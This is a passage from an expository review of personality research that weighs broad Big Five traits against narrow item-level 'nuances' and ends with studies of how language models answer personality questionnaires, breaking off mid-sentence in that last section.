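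Nearly all of these links are tiny. The median correlation with age, ignoring signs, was .04, and the largest was .13. Henry and colleagues measured sex differences with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The median for the residuals was .05 and the largest was .27. With a *d* of .27, a randomly chosen woman scores higher than a randomly chosen man 58% of the time.

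That largest difference was for "I feel like crying when I see other people crying". Women agreed with it more, by .82 for the raw item and .27 for its residual. Leftover facet variance could produce the residual difference, so it need not reflect a sex difference in a nuance. If, as before, each item correlates at .6 with its facet, the three other items remove 63% of the facet from this one. If the whole difference of .82 came from the facet, 37% of it, or .30, would remain. Dividing by the residual's smaller standard deviation of .88 gives a *d* of about .35. Removing the other facets as well might lower this to about .24, and the observed .27 lies between these two values.

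An item about buying stolen property when short of money is a better example. Older people agreed with it slightly less, with a correlation with age of −.06 for the raw item and −.13 for the residual. If the residual correlation came from a leftover piece of the facet, it would normally be weaker than the raw one, but here it was stronger.

In *Development is in the details*, Mõttus and Rozgonjuk (2019) measured how strong the links between personality and age are when combined. They used online survey data from 24,000 people aged 18 to 50, spread evenly across age groups, who had answered a 300-item questionnaire with 30 facets. As in the prediction studies, they used elastic net models to estimate people's ages from their answers and tested the models on new groups.

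| Predictors | Correlation with actual age | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 domains | .28 | 8% |
| 30 facets | .44 | 19% |
| 120 items | .54 | 29% |
| 300 items | .65 | 42% |

The 120 items come from a shorter version of the same questionnaire, whose designer had left out the items with the most specific content. The other 180 items still improved the estimates considerably, so the relevant differences are probably spread over many narrow traits.

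When Mõttus and Rozgonjuk removed all 30 facets from the items, the residuals predicted age exactly as well as the items had. They consider this perhaps their most dramatic result and conclude that age differences are mostly in nuances. But as in the earlier prediction studies, a model that uses all the residuals can reconstruct the facets, and with about 16,000 people in the fitting group, the elastic net's penalty does little to prevent this. So we would expect the same result even if facets accounted for a good part of the age differences.

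The correlations for individual items are more convincing. In 15 of the 30 facets, some items rose significantly with age while others fell. A change in the facet alone would move all its items in the same direction. Within Achievement Striving, older people reported working harder but having a weaker urge to succeed. Within Orderliness, they kept their surroundings tidier but cared less about things being "just right". Within Assertiveness, they were more likely to take charge but less likely to try to influence others.

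### Why age differences are not the same as change

These studies compared 50-year-olds with 18-year-olds born 32 years later, rather than following the same people as they aged. The two age groups differed by an average of 0.25 standard deviations per item on the 300-item questionnaire. If people born each year answered 0.008 standard deviations differently from those born the year before, the same gap would appear even if nobody changed with age. Self-selection can also create a false trend, because the 50-year-olds who take personality tests online may be less typical of their age group than the 18-year-olds who do.

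Studies that follow the same people over time sometimes give different results from studies that compare age groups. Mõttus and Rozgonjuk cite an American study in which older people scored lower than younger people on Competence, a facet of Conscientiousness. When the researchers followed the same people, their Competence rose until middle age and then declined.

Even a correct average may describe few individuals. If half of a group becomes more talkative and the other half becomes less so by the same amount, the average doesn't change. *Within-Trait Heterogeneity in Age Group Differences in Personality Domains and Facets* (2015) acknowledges that interpreting averages requires assuming they have some relevance to a typical person. It argues that, under this assumption, opposite age trends within a facet probably reflect several separate developmental processes.

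Evidence from repeated measurements is more mixed. *Beyond Big Five trait domains* (2023) followed facets from midlife to old age and found that their average changes largely mirrored those in their domains, but changes in people's rank relative to each other varied much more. The study did not examine traits narrower than facets, but it suggests that comparing age groups may exaggerate how differently narrow traits develop on average.

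### A test for where a change happened

A coaching programme can show more directly whether one narrow trait changes without the others, because researchers measure the same people before and after they try to change. In *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022) analysed a three-month smartphone programme. Participants chose one Big Five trait to change. A chatbot gave them daily information, feedback and encouragement, and helped them reflect on themselves and try new behaviour.

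An earlier analysis found that the coached participants changed more than a waiting-list group on the trait they had chosen. But a higher Extraversion score can come from a small rise in every part of Extraversion or a large rise in one part. To tell these apart, Olaru and colleagues used *measurement invariance testing*, which checks whether the relation between a trait and its indicators stays the same over time.

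The method starts from a model of each indicator's average at time $t$:

$$\bar{x}_{jt}=\tau_{jt}+\lambda_{jt}\,\kappa_t$$

Here $\kappa_t$ is the group's average level on the latent trait. The loading $\lambda_{jt}$ shows how strongly indicator $j$ reflects the trait, and the intercept $\tau_{jt}$ is the indicator's expected value when the trait is at zero. Researchers fit increasingly strict versions of the model:

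1. *Configural*: the same indicators belong to the trait at each time, but loadings and intercepts may differ.
2. *Metric*: the loadings must stay the same.
3. *Scalar*: the intercepts must stay the same too.

In the scalar model, the averages can change only through the trait. Each indicator must then change in proportion to its loading:

$$\Delta\bar{x}_j=\lambda_j\,\Delta\kappa$$

Suppose three facets of Extraversion have loadings of 1, .8 and .6. If Extraversion as a whole rises by .5, the facets should rise by .5, .4 and .3. If they actually rise by .9, .1 and .2, no single change in Extraversion ($\Delta\kappa$) explains all three, and the scalar model will fit the data noticeably worse than the metric model.

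Olaru and colleagues measured the loss of fit with the *comparative fit index* (CFI), which compares a model's fit with that of a model in which all the indicators are unrelated. A perfect score is 1. They counted a drop of more than .002 at the scalar step as a violation. In simulated data, this rule detected 73% of violations and wrongly flagged 3% of cases without one.

They ran the test on each domain, with its three facet scores as indicators, and on each facet, with its four items as indicators. In either case, a violation means that the indicators changed unequally. Mõttus and Rozgonjuk had run a similar test across age groups, with a looser limit of .010. In their test, 16 of the 30 facets failed at the scalar step by the CFI, although all 30 passed by another index of fit.

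A violation of scalar invariance may mean either that people changed in only part of a trait or that they came to understand a question differently. Passing the test is also weak evidence when nothing has changed, because zero change in every indicator fits the scalar model perfectly.

### What changed during the coaching

Of the 1,523 people who completed the first questionnaire, 552 also completed the one at the end. Olaru and colleagues analysed the three largest groups: 168 people who wanted less Negative Emotionality (the questionnaire's name for Neuroticism), 140 who wanted more Conscientiousness and 110 who wanted more Extraversion. The table gives the changes in self-ratings since the start, in standard deviations.

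| Goal | Facet | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| More Extraversion | Sociability | +0.89 | +1.00 |
| | Assertiveness | +0.12 (n.s.) | +0.15 (n.s.) |
| | Energy level | +0.20 (n.s.) | +0.17 (n.s.) |
| More Conscientiousness | Productiveness | +0.64 | +0.93 |
| | Organisation | +0.42 | +0.49 |
| | Responsibility | −0.09 (n.s.) | +0.19 (n.s.) |
| Less Negative Emotionality | Anxiety | −0.57 | −0.89 |
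| | Emotional volatility | −0.36 | −0.39 |
| | Depression | −0.22 | −0.36 |

(n.s. = not statistically significant.)

All three domains failed the scalar test. CFI fell by .018 for Extraversion, .013 for Conscientiousness and .003 for Negative Emotionality, which is barely over the limit. After three months, the three Extraversion facets had risen by an average of 0.40, but none had risen by close to that amount. People who wanted to be more extraverted reported becoming much more sociable but hardly any more assertive or energetic.

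In four of the nine facets, the items also changed by different amounts. In the depression facet, people became more optimistic after setbacks and more comfortable with themselves, but did not report feeling sad or depressed any less often. The facet score still improved, so someone who saw only the score might have concluded that the coaching reduced low mood. Of the assertiveness items, only "Has an assertive personality" changed.

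These item results are less certain than the facet results. In the responsibility facet, people rated themselves as more steady and dependable but not as more reliable, although the two mean nearly the same thing. If a nuance had changed, ratings on both items should have changed. The participants may have changed how they used one word to describe themselves, or the difference may be partly chance, since the analysis was exploratory and covered many items.

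The coaching also changed things that people were not working on. Olaru and colleagues compared each group with all the participants who had chosen a different domain. In these comparison groups, seven of the nine facets failed the scalar test over time, more than in the groups that had targeted them. For example, people became more comfortable with themselves even if they were not trying to reduce Negative Emotionality. Exercises common to all the goals, such as self-reflection, may have had this effect.

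*Regression to the mean* could explain some of the improvement. People who score unusually low once tend to score closer to average the next time, because part of their low score was due to chance. The Extraversion group started 1.11 standard deviations below the others on sociability and only 0.40 below on assertiveness and energy, so sociability should rebound most. But with a typical facet reliability of .77, the rebound should be only about 23% of 1.11, or 0.26, far less than the observed 0.89. The Conscientiousness group started 1.14 below the others on responsibility, which didn't rebound at all.

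Differences in effort are a more likely reason for the uneven changes. In another study, people who could choose only three facets to change preferred sociability to assertiveness or energy, and productiveness to organisation or responsibility. Participants in the coaching programme may have worked mostly on the facets they cared about. In that case, the results show that sociability can rise while assertiveness stays about the same, but not that assertiveness is harder to change.

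The participants' friends, relatives and partners mostly did not confirm the changes. They rated 342 participants on a shorter questionnaire, and their ratings of the Conscientiousness and Negative Emotionality facets did not change significantly. In the Extraversion group, they reported no significant rise in sociability, the facet on which participants reported their greatest improvement. They did report a rise of 0.40 in assertiveness after six months (p = .019), although participants reported almost none. Across nine facets and two follow-ups, the probability of getting at least one p-value this low by chance is roughly 29% if the tests are independent.

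The observer groups were small, with data for only 76 people in the Extraversion group after three months and 54 after six, so the study could easily have missed moderate changes. Most observers also knew the participants very well and may have dismissed new behaviour as a passing phase. Participants could have been more sociable mainly with strangers, where their old friends would not see it. Olaru et al. suggest that future studies ask co-workers or recent acquaintances, whose opinions of the participants are less fixed.

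## What narrow traits imply for theories of broad traits

If coaching makes someone more sociable but no more assertive, her Extraversion score goes up. Whether her Extraversion itself has gone up depends on what a broad trait is, and psychologists disagree about that. Some regard it as a cause of the behaviour that questionnaires describe, some as a network of characteristics that influence one another, and some as a convenient sum of narrower traits.

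### Cause, network or sum

On the *common-cause* account, Extraversion is something real in a person that causes talkative, sociable and assertive behaviour. Mõttus (2016), in *Towards more rigorous personality trait-outcome research*, calls such a cause a "generator". If John's generator is weaker than Jane's, that one difference makes him both go to fewer parties and talk less. McCrae and Costa's Five-Factor Theory is a common-cause account, as is Colin DeYoung's Cybernetic Big Five Theory, which equates a trait with the usual level at which certain psychological processes work.

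In the *network* account, characteristics correlate because they affect each other directly, not because they share an underlying cause. For example, someone who likes people goes to parties, practises talking to strangers there, and comes to enjoy company more. On this account, extraversion is a name for a cluster of characteristics that reinforce each other.

On the *sum* account, a broad trait is a total that researchers find useful. Mõttus compares it to socioeconomic status, which combines education, income, occupation and housing. A good education helps people get well-paid jobs, which help them buy comfortable homes, so there is no need to assume that a hidden quantity of status produces all three.

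McCrae has proposed an intermediate view, in which a trait is a union of partly independent characteristics with overlapping causes. For example, one gene might affect warmth and sociability, and another sociability and energy, without any gene affecting all three.

To see what these accounts predict about item residuals, write a person's answer to item $j$ as

$$x_j=\lambda_j T+s_j+e_j$$

where $T$ is the broad trait, $\lambda_j$ is the item's loading on it, $s_j$ is specific to the item and $e_j$ is random error.

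| Account | Why items correlate | What is left after removing the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause, interchangeable items | The trait produces them all | Random error only |
| Common cause, items with other causes too | The trait produces part of each | Error and specific content, unrelated from item to item |
| Network | They influence one another | Error, specific content and extra links between neighbours |
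| Sum | For any reason | Anything |

Only the account in the first row conflicts with the evidence that residuals are stable, visible to others and partly heritable. Few theorists' views depend on that version. When Mõttus describes the common-cause account, he allows each item to reflect real influences besides the trait.

The prediction studies don't show which of the remaining accounts is right either. Mõttus and colleagues suggest that when items predict life outcomes better than domains do, the link is due to narrow characteristics rather than latent traits. But if a real common cause influenced every item, the items would still predict better in a large sample, because together they contain both $T$ and all the $s_j$.

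The pattern of correlations among narrow traits is slightly more informative. A common cause that raises two characteristics must also make them correlate. Schwaba, Rhemtulla and colleagues (2020), in *A facet atlas*, cite an apparent exception within Openness. Imagination correlates with both absorption (being easily caught up in an experience) and intellect, but absorption and intellect do not correlate with each other. This fits McCrae's overlapping causes, or a network, better than a single cause of all three. A defender of common causes can still reply that several narrower causes operate below the broad one.

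Often, though, the correlations fit several accounts equally well. Suppose three items correlate with one another at .36. Each could have a loading of .6 on a common cause, since .6 × .6 = .36. The same correlations would arise without a common cause if a one-standard-deviation increase in any of the three characteristics the items measure directly raised each of the other two by .15 standard deviations.

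### The proportionality test

Mõttus proposes a sharper test, which uses the items' links with something outside the questionnaire. Suppose a trait correlates with an outcome $y$, and the items correlate with $y$ only because they reflect the trait. An item that reflects the trait strongly should then correlate with the outcome more than an item that reflects it weakly. In standardised units,

$$r(x_j,y)=\lambda_j\, r(T,y)$$

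The equation follows from the one above if $s_j$ and $e_j$ are unrelated to the outcome. So if the data depart from it by more than sampling error can explain, something specific to the item is also related to the outcome.

Take three items with loadings of .7, .6 and .5, and a trait that correlates at .30 with the outcome.

| Loading | Expected correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| .7 | .7 × .30 = .21 | .35 |
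| .6 | .6 × .30 = .18 | .05 |
| .5 | .5 × .30 = .15 | .05 |

The observed values point to the first item, not the trait. They also break Mõttus's rule of thumb, derived from the equation, that no item should correlate more strongly with the outcome than the trait does. In his example, Conscientiousness correlates at .25 with income and the item "I am self-disciplined" loads at .50 on Conscientiousness, so the item should correlate with income at no more than .125.

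A researcher who looked only at the trait would miss the problem. Mõttus, Wood and colleagues (2020), in *Descriptive, predictive and explanatory personality research*, give a formula for estimating a trait's correlation with an outcome from those of its items:

$$r(T,y)=\frac{\sum_j \lambda_j\, r(x_j,y)}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

This gives .33/1.10 = .30 for the expected correlations and .30/1.10 = .27 for the observed ones, which is nearly the same. When the researcher drops the first item, the expected correlations still give .30, but the observed ones give .055/.61 = .09.

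The test needs a fairly large sample. With 100 people, a small correlation has a standard error of about .10, so an observed .05 is compatible with an expected .15. Mõttus also acknowledges that the existing software for dropping items one by one ignores differences in the items' loadings. He suggests instead drawing many random sets of 10 to 20 items from a long scale and comparing the results. When he and his co-workers did this with the 48 items of each NEO domain, the domains' correlations with age varied substantially between sets.

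The idea is older than research on nuances. Charles Spearman, who founded the statistical study of intelligence, stated in 1927 that the choice of indicators should not matter when measuring a general ability. Mõttus added that personality researchers should check this every time they link a trait to an outcome.

### Links that fail and links that pass

The best-known failure is the link between Impulsiveness and body weight, which depended on two items about overeating. In a second case, a study of Britons aged 60 to 90 assessed frailty by combining 44 measures of health, senses and thinking. More extraverted people were less frail, but the link came entirely from two items, "active" and "lively". The link with Conscientiousness came largely from "hard-working". These items may partly restate the outcome, since frail people find it difficult to be active.

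Whole facets can also relate to an outcome in ways that the broad trait alone cannot explain. Studies have found that some facets of Conscientiousness correlate with higher BMI and others with lower BMI. Differences in the facets' loadings on the trait can make correlations larger or smaller, but they cannot reverse the sign when all the loadings are positive.

Other links hold across all of a facet's items, as Uku Vainik and co-workers found in 2015 for the associations of the Assertiveness and Order facets with BMI. This supports treating these two facets as units, but the finding doesn't extend to Extraversion and Conscientiousness as a whole. Mõttus thinks that many links, perhaps most, would hold across items, but few studies report the correlations needed to show this.

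Researchers may learn little even from a clear failure. For example, the finding that people who eat too much weigh more adds little to our understanding of personality. Mõttus accepts this but argues that a trivial finding is better than a false claim about impulsive people in general.

### Objections to the test

Thirty-five researchers commented on the article in the same journal. Their comments and Mõttus's reply are published together as Asendorpf, Baumert and colleagues (2016), *Open Peer Commentary and Author's Response*. Most commenters supported analysing items, but several denied that unequal correlations count against a broad trait.

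In *Beware of Indirect Effects*, Baumert, Schmitt and Blum (2016) describe an invented case in which Extraversion makes people both more sociable and more dominant. Sociability helps them find a partner, while dominance damages their relationships. Suppose sociability and dominance each have a loading of .6 on Extraversion, and their effects on being married are +.3 and −.3. The two traits then correlate at .36, so sociability correlates with marriage at .3 − .3 × .36 = .19 and dominance at −.19. Under the test, Extraversion would appear to play no role, although it affects marriage through both traits.

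Mõttus replies that Extraversion should then be measured independently of sociability and dominance, so that researchers can examine its own link with marriage. In this example the link would be zero, because the two routes cancel exactly. Baumert and her co-authors suggest separating the part of each facet that comes from Extraversion from the part that does not. That would not reveal the two routes here either, since the part that comes from Extraversion is also unrelated to marriage. Their more promising proposal is to define a trait by a mechanism, such as the brain's responsiveness to stimulation, and then change that mechanism experimentally.

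A second objection, from van Bork, Rhemtulla and Borsboom's *Composites Can Be Causal Too* (2016), is that a sum can itself be a cause. Mõttus had argued that if a trait is only a sum, its parts cause the outcomes. The time it takes to find a seat on a train, however, depends on the total number of men and women on board. Once that total is known, knowing how many are women doesn't improve the prediction. The number of high heels on the train, on the other hand, depends on the number of women in particular. A broad trait could work like the passenger total for some outcomes and not for others.

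If they are right, a trait could pass the proportionality test without being a common cause. A trait that is only the sum of its items would, in principle, produce a slightly different pattern of correlations. Suppose the outcome depends equally on each of the three items in the example above, and their average correlation with it is again .18. The correlations would then be about .19, .18 and .17 instead of .21, .18 and .15. Detecting differences of .02 would take roughly 10,000 people, and on a long scale the two patterns are almost identical.

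A trait can also fail the test because of another broad trait. Warmth is linked to both Extraversion and Agreeableness, and some questionnaires place it in the first and others in the second. If Agreeableness makes marriages happier and Extraversion doesn't, a warmth item in an Extraversion scale will predict marital happiness better than the scale's other items. This would look like the effect of a nuance when it is really the effect of Agreeableness. The problem could be common. Schwaba and colleagues mapped 268 facet scales from 13 questionnaires, all completed by members of one American community sample, and found that most facets mixed content from several Big Five domains.

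### The argument for moving beyond a few broad traits

Asendorpf (2016), in *Causal Unity of Broader Traits is an Illusion*, goes further than Mõttus. He considers broad traits useful for describing people and predicting what will happen to them, but not for explaining it. As an example, he cites a 1959 study of psychiatric patients in which the best predictor of relapse was the thickness of a patient's file in inches. A thick file predicts relapse well because it reflects long and complicated problems, but it doesn't show what those problems are or how to treat them.

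Mõttus and colleagues developed the case more fully in a 2020 paper in the *European Journal of Personality*. They argue that description, prediction and explanation are separate goals, and that a few broad traits are not automatically the best tool for any of them. The 16 co-authors note that they do not agree on every point.

For description, they mainly argue that anyone can use the formula above to calculate domain results from item results, but nobody can recover item results from a published domain score. They therefore want journals to publish the correlations for every item. Detailed results would also help explain disagreements between studies. For example, the links of Openness and Extraversion with age differ between questionnaires, probably because each questionnaire samples different narrow traits under the same name.

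For prediction, they recommend measuring more characteristics, even if that means having fewer participants. They expect that 3,000 people answering 200 items will often be more useful than 12,000 people answering 50, although both give 600,000 answers.

Their argument about explanation starts from the fact that people can reach the same score in many ways. They simulated a trait with five independent parts, each of which could be low, medium or high, and looked at the simulated people whose totals were almost exactly average. Only 7% were medium on all five parts. The rest had hundreds of different combinations of parts and random error. Two people with the same Extraversion score may therefore have little in common that a single cause could explain.

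Narrow traits may be hard to explain. If thousands of influences each contribute a little, as in genetics, identifying any one of them explains almost nothing. Mõttus and colleagues think researchers who study general differences between people may have to settle for broad principles. They expect specific causes to be easier to find for specific behaviour in specific situations.

### The case for keeping them

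Broad traits summarise personality in five scores, which a doctor, a teacher or another researcher can remember and compare. They couldn't do that with 240 item scores. Broad traits have also allowed findings to accumulate across studies that used different questions, whereas a prediction formula built from single items works only for people who answered those items.

Domain scores are also reliable. Items from the same NEO domain typically correlate with each other at only .10 to .20, but a sum of 48 such items has an internal consistency of .84 to .92. Single items have a retest reliability of about .65. D. Angus Clark and two co-authors objected to item-level analysis because single items are less reliable and because testing hundreds of them produces false positives. Mõttus replied that psychologists exaggerate the unreliability of single items, and that many of them capture real differences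 between people. To limit false positives, he recommended large samples, stricter significance thresholds and independent replications.

Broad scores might also carry over better to new groups, because they depend less on the details of one sample. Mõttus and colleagues concede that an item model's advantage could shrink or reverse in a different population. In the evidence so far, item models kept their advantage when researchers moved them from Estonian speakers to Russian and English speakers, and between education groups in the vaccination study.

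Some psychologists defend broad traits as real. In 2014, Brent Roberts and colleagues described Conscientiousness as a coherent psychological and biological entity that influences its facets. According to Mõttus's summary of the 2016 comments, Christopher Nave and David Funder also argued that traits are real. They, along with Sara Weston and Joshua Jackson, worried that questioning this could harm the field's progress. McCrae and Daniel Ozer thought psychologists know too little about the structure of traits to separate one causal influence from another, and should document associations for now.

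Mõttus agrees that too little is known, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if the evidence for a broad cause is weak, researchers should interpret a link at whatever level gives the most consistent results. In his new analysis of BMI in Estonia, predictions from three items, two about overeating and one about giving up on self-improvement, correlated at .27 with actual BMI, compared with .25 for all 30 facets together. He concludes that there may be no need to bring in broader traits. However, the facets' predictions still correlated at .18 with BMI after he removed the best items from them, so overeating and giving up are not the whole link between personality and weight.

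Broad traits can be worth keeping even if they are not real. William Revelle and Lorien Elleman called them useful fictions for telling coherent stories. Arthur Poropat took a middle position in *Wrong premise, right direction, but let's go further* (2016). He considered narrower scales more promising for causal research, but only if researchers can show that each scale measures a single factor, has support from biological evidence and fits a basic psychological theory. Few nuances would currently meet these conditions.

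### Building item pools from the bottom up

Most questionnaires started from the domains. Their designers chose a few broad traits, divided them into facets and wrote items for each facet, which left out anything that did not belong to one of the chosen traits. Condon and colleagues (2020), in *Bottom Up Construction of a Personality Taxonomy*, propose to work in the other direction, in six steps:

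1. Collect a very broad pool of candidate items.
2. Evaluate and document the properties of each item.
3. Test the suitable items twice on the same people, to find out which give repeatable answers.
4. Have several people rate the same person on the items that pass, and compare the ratings.
5. Combine data from diverse samples, to check that the results hold in different populations.
6. Test how well the items predict outcomes in various settings.

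The order of the steps is flexible, and researchers would repeat them as they add and remove items. Condon and colleagues prefer phrases to the single adjectives that the Big Five originally came from. Someone can be afraid of heights but not of strangers, so "fearful" is hard to rate without knowing the situation. Few respondents would understand "arbitrative", but most can judge whether friends and family often ask them to help resolve fights.

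The 100 Nuances of Personality pool, which Arumäe and colleagues used to study vaccination, follows this approach. Its designers drew most of the items from two large public collections. When two items correlated highly, they dropped the one with less varied answers. They then tested the remaining items for retest reliability, overlap, and coverage of established questionnaires such as the NEO and HEXACO. They deliberately kept a few near-duplicates, such as "Am always worried about something" and "Rarely worry", because a person who agrees with both is probably answering carelessly or agreeing with everything.

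Arumäe and colleagues left 92 of the 198 items out of the domain scores, and these items had loadings below .40 on all five domains. This does not show that nearly half of personality lies outside the Big Five, because an item with a loading of .35 on two domains would also be among the 92, and the designers had deliberately looked for items that overlap little.

Condon and colleagues believe that there are at least thousands of nuances, despite the "100" in the pool's name, and that no complete list is possible. New technology keeps creating habits and preferences, and some characteristics may vary only within small groups of people.

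They define a nuance as the lowest level at which answers still contain something reliable and specific, so the number of nuances also depends on the data. Two items measure the same nuance if neither has reliable content that the other lacks. Suppose the difference between two similar items has a retest correlation of only .05. A study of 350 people would probably miss it and count one nuance, while a study of about 3,100 would have an 80% chance of detecting it and counting two. Adding new items to the pool can also change the count, because content that looked specific to one item may turn out to be shared.

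### Differences between people and change within one person

Studies mostly compare people with each other, however many questionnaire items they use. If sociability and talkativeness correlate at .36, people who are one standard deviation above the mean in sociability are, on average, .36 standard deviations above the mean in talkativeness. This correlation does not show that a person who becomes more sociable will start to talk more.

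For example, experienced typists are faster and more accurate than beginners, so across people, higher speed goes with fewer mistakes. But if one typist tries to type faster than usual, she will probably make more mistakes. The differences between people come from practice, which does not change when she speeds up.

The three accounts of a broad trait make different predictions about such changes, even when they fit the same correlations. For example, they predict different results if someone raises one of the three characteristics discussed earlier, which all correlate at .36, by a full standard deviation and keeps it there.

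- If a common cause with loadings of .6 produced the correlations, the other two characteristics do not change. Strengthening the cause itself by one standard deviation would raise all three by .6.
- If the characteristics influence each other with a strength of .15, each of the other two eventually rises by .15/(1 − .15), or about .18.
- If the trait is only a sum, the total rises, but this account makes no prediction about the other two. That depends on why they correlate.

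The person's total score goes up in each case, so the score alone cannot show which account is right.

Mõttus and colleagues give further reasons why differences between people may not match changes within one person. Genes and parents' social status help explain why people differ, but they hardly change during one person's adult life. People differ meaningfully in how artistic they are, but it makes little sense to ask how artistic someone is from one hour to the next. Some links may also hold only for certain people. Going to parties might make one person more confident and another more anxious, so the average effect would describe neither.

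Changing one component of a composite can show whether that component matters on its own. Mõttus cites a study of American Indian children whose families received extra income, while the other components of socioeconomic status were not targeted. The children later had fewer psychiatric problems, which suggests that income itself contributes to the link between status and mental health.

The coached participants reported more sociability but hardly more assertiveness, which could fit either a common-cause or a network theory of Extraversion. Their sociability may have changed while a cause it shares with assertiveness stayed the same, or the two characteristics may be only weakly connected in a network. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to change one characteristic in randomly chosen people and measure the others repeatedly, because effects in a network take time to spread.

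## Language models' answers to personality questionnaires

Such an experiment is hard to run on people but much easier on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers can train a copy of a model to change one behaviour, then give the original and the copy the same questionnaire as often as they like. The comparison is useful only if the answers measure something about the model, and recent studies give several reasons to doubt this.

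### How a model fills in a questionnaire

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece and picks one. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable piece, so the same question should get the same answer every time. At higher temperatures the answers can vary.

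Researchers give a model a questionnaire by sending it a short text, the *prompt*, which contains instructions, one statement, the answer scale and a request to reply with a single number. They usually send each statement separately, so the model has no record of its earlier answers, whereas a person who has just described herself as shy may remember this when the next statement is about parties.

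Researchers also have to specify whom the answers should describe. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, told each model to answer as itself, based on its usual tendencies, and to reply "N/A" if a statement had no stable counterpart in an AI. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, compared three versions of the instructions. One didn't specify who was answering, one asked for the answers of a typical human, and one asked the model to answer for itself, using whatever in its own workings came closest to the human experience.

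### What takes the place of a person

Retest reliability, agreement between raters and heritability all describe differences between people, so researchers studying language models have to decide what counts as one respondent.

The closest equivalent is to count each model as a person. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, did this with 56 models. But models are few, and many are related. Meyer and colleagues counted different-sized models from the same family as separate respondents because each was trained separately, and they acknowledge that what makes a model an individual is an open question.

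Another option is to give one model many *personas*, for example by telling it to answer as an elderly or a right-wing person. The correlations between items show which characteristics the model associates when it describes people, but they may be weak evidence about the model itself. Researchers can also treat repeated answers to the same prompt as separate respondents. If they send every item separately, those answers differ only by chance, so the items should not correlate.

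Even if each model counts as one respondent, there are too few models to repeat the human studies of item residuals. Suppose a researcher used data from 56 models to remove the variance that an item shares with 30 facets. In a sample this small, 30 columns of random numbers would be expected to explain 30/55, or 55%, of the item's variance, so the residual would depend heavily on chance.

| Test in people | Closest counterpart in models | Main difference |
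|---|---|---|
| Retest reliability | Sending the same prompt again | Captures only the randomness in choosing an answer |
| Stability over years | Comparing successive versions of a model | A new version is a different system, not an older one |
| Agreement with a second rater | Comparing answers with observed behaviour | Behaviour has to be scored for the same trait |
| Heritability in twins | None | No pairs with a known difference in shared causes |
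| Out-of-sample prediction | Predicting behaviour in new tasks or new models | Few independent models to test on |

A model can pass a retest much more easily than a person can, because at temperature zero its repeated answers should be identical, whatever the item measures. A more demanding test is to change the wording, the order of the answer options or the language, and see whether the differences between models remain.

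Observed behaviour can replace a friend's rating because it does not depend on how the model uses a five-point scale. Language models have no equivalent of twins, because models from the same company share training data and methods to an unknown degree. Such models are also not always alike. Shao and colleagues found that two Claude models had nearly the same profile, while two versions of Gemini 2.5 differed clearly.

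### Repeatable answers from nine models

Shao and colleagues gave nine models, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, seven questionnaires totalling 157 items. The questionnaires covered the Big Five, moral views, thinking style, social dominance and sadistic impulses. They gave each model the full set five times in English and five times in Chinese, for 14,130 planned answers.

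Most of the models gave highly repeatable answers to the items. The answers also differed enough between models that a statistical classifier could identify which of the nine had produced a set of answers 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. A classifier trained on the English answers could identify the model for up to 78% of the Chinese sets, and one trained on the Chinese answers could do so for up to 73% of the English sets.

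Shao and colleagues measured this repeatability within each model, by checking whether the statements it had rated highly got high ratings again. Retest reliability in the human studies instead compares people on one item. If all nine models always answered 5 to a statement about caring for others and 1 to a statement about enjoying cruelty, every model would have a perfect repeat correlation, even though the models would not differ from each other.

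The classifier uses differences between models, but these differences need not be narrow. It could identify a model by its broad traits or by a tendency to choose high numbers, and Shao and colleagues did not remove either from the item answers.

The language results look more like evidence of narrow differences. Switching from English to Chinese changed some items much more than others, and which items changed depended on the model. However, the researchers say they did not adjust these changes for an underlying trait, so a shift in a broad trait could explain some of them. Translation could explain others, since a Chinese sentence may be slightly stronger or weaker than the English one.

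Models also left 13.3% of the items unanswered, ranging from 1.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The items they most often left blank included ones on extraversion and emotional stability. These figures understate how often models declined to answer, because the researchers sent an item up to five times and kept the first valid number, even if the model had declined on earlier attempts.

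### One component across 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki and colleagues studied 50 models' answers to 45 questionnaires, including the HEXACO and the Big Five Inventory–2. They reduced each questionnaire to a single score per model, a weighted sum based on the main dimension in that questionnaire's answers. They then applied *principal component analysis* to the 45 scores, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models, then the next one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. With the neutral prompt, the first component explained 47.1% of the variance and the second 12.0%.

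The 47.1% is a share of the variance in questionnaire scores, not in answers to individual items. Reducing a questionnaire to one score discards most of what is specific to its items before the main analysis. For the HEXACO, the main dimension accounted for only 29% of the variance in item answers. A large first component is therefore compatible with a lot of narrow variation, though much of that variation could be random error.

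The component seems partly to reflect how readily a model claims to have an inner life. Three psychology students, who did not know the hypothesis, rated what each of 289 statements implied about someone who agreed with it. Models with high scores on the component tended to agree more with statements about feelings and experiences (standardised weight .23) and less with statements that make a person look good (−.41). Together, six rated properties explained 22% of the variation in the statements' correlations with the component.

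Results from the other prompts support this interpretation. When the models had to answer as a typical human, their answers varied about 61% less than with the neutral prompt. The items on which disagreement fell most included some about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy, but also some about persistence and concern with appearance. Much of the disagreement between models may therefore be about whether to describe themselves in human terms. Two versions of the same model can differ greatly in this respect. GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.3 on a component that ranged from −10.3 to 8.1.

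Plisiecki and colleagues also report a repeat correlation across models, which is closer to the human measure. Three statements from two anxiety questionnaires happened to appear twice in identical prompts. The two answers matched in 70.5% of cases and correlated at .55, compared with a median of about .65 for HEXACO items in people, but three statements are too few for a firm comparison. They also found 35 statements that appeared in more than one questionnaire with the same answer scale. Across models, the average answer to these statements correlated at .915 between the two appearances. But an average over such varied statements would also repeat well if some models tended to choose higher numbers.

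### Agreeing with opposite statements

Pairs of opposite statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", can reveal that habit. Meyer and colleagues describe respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$ as

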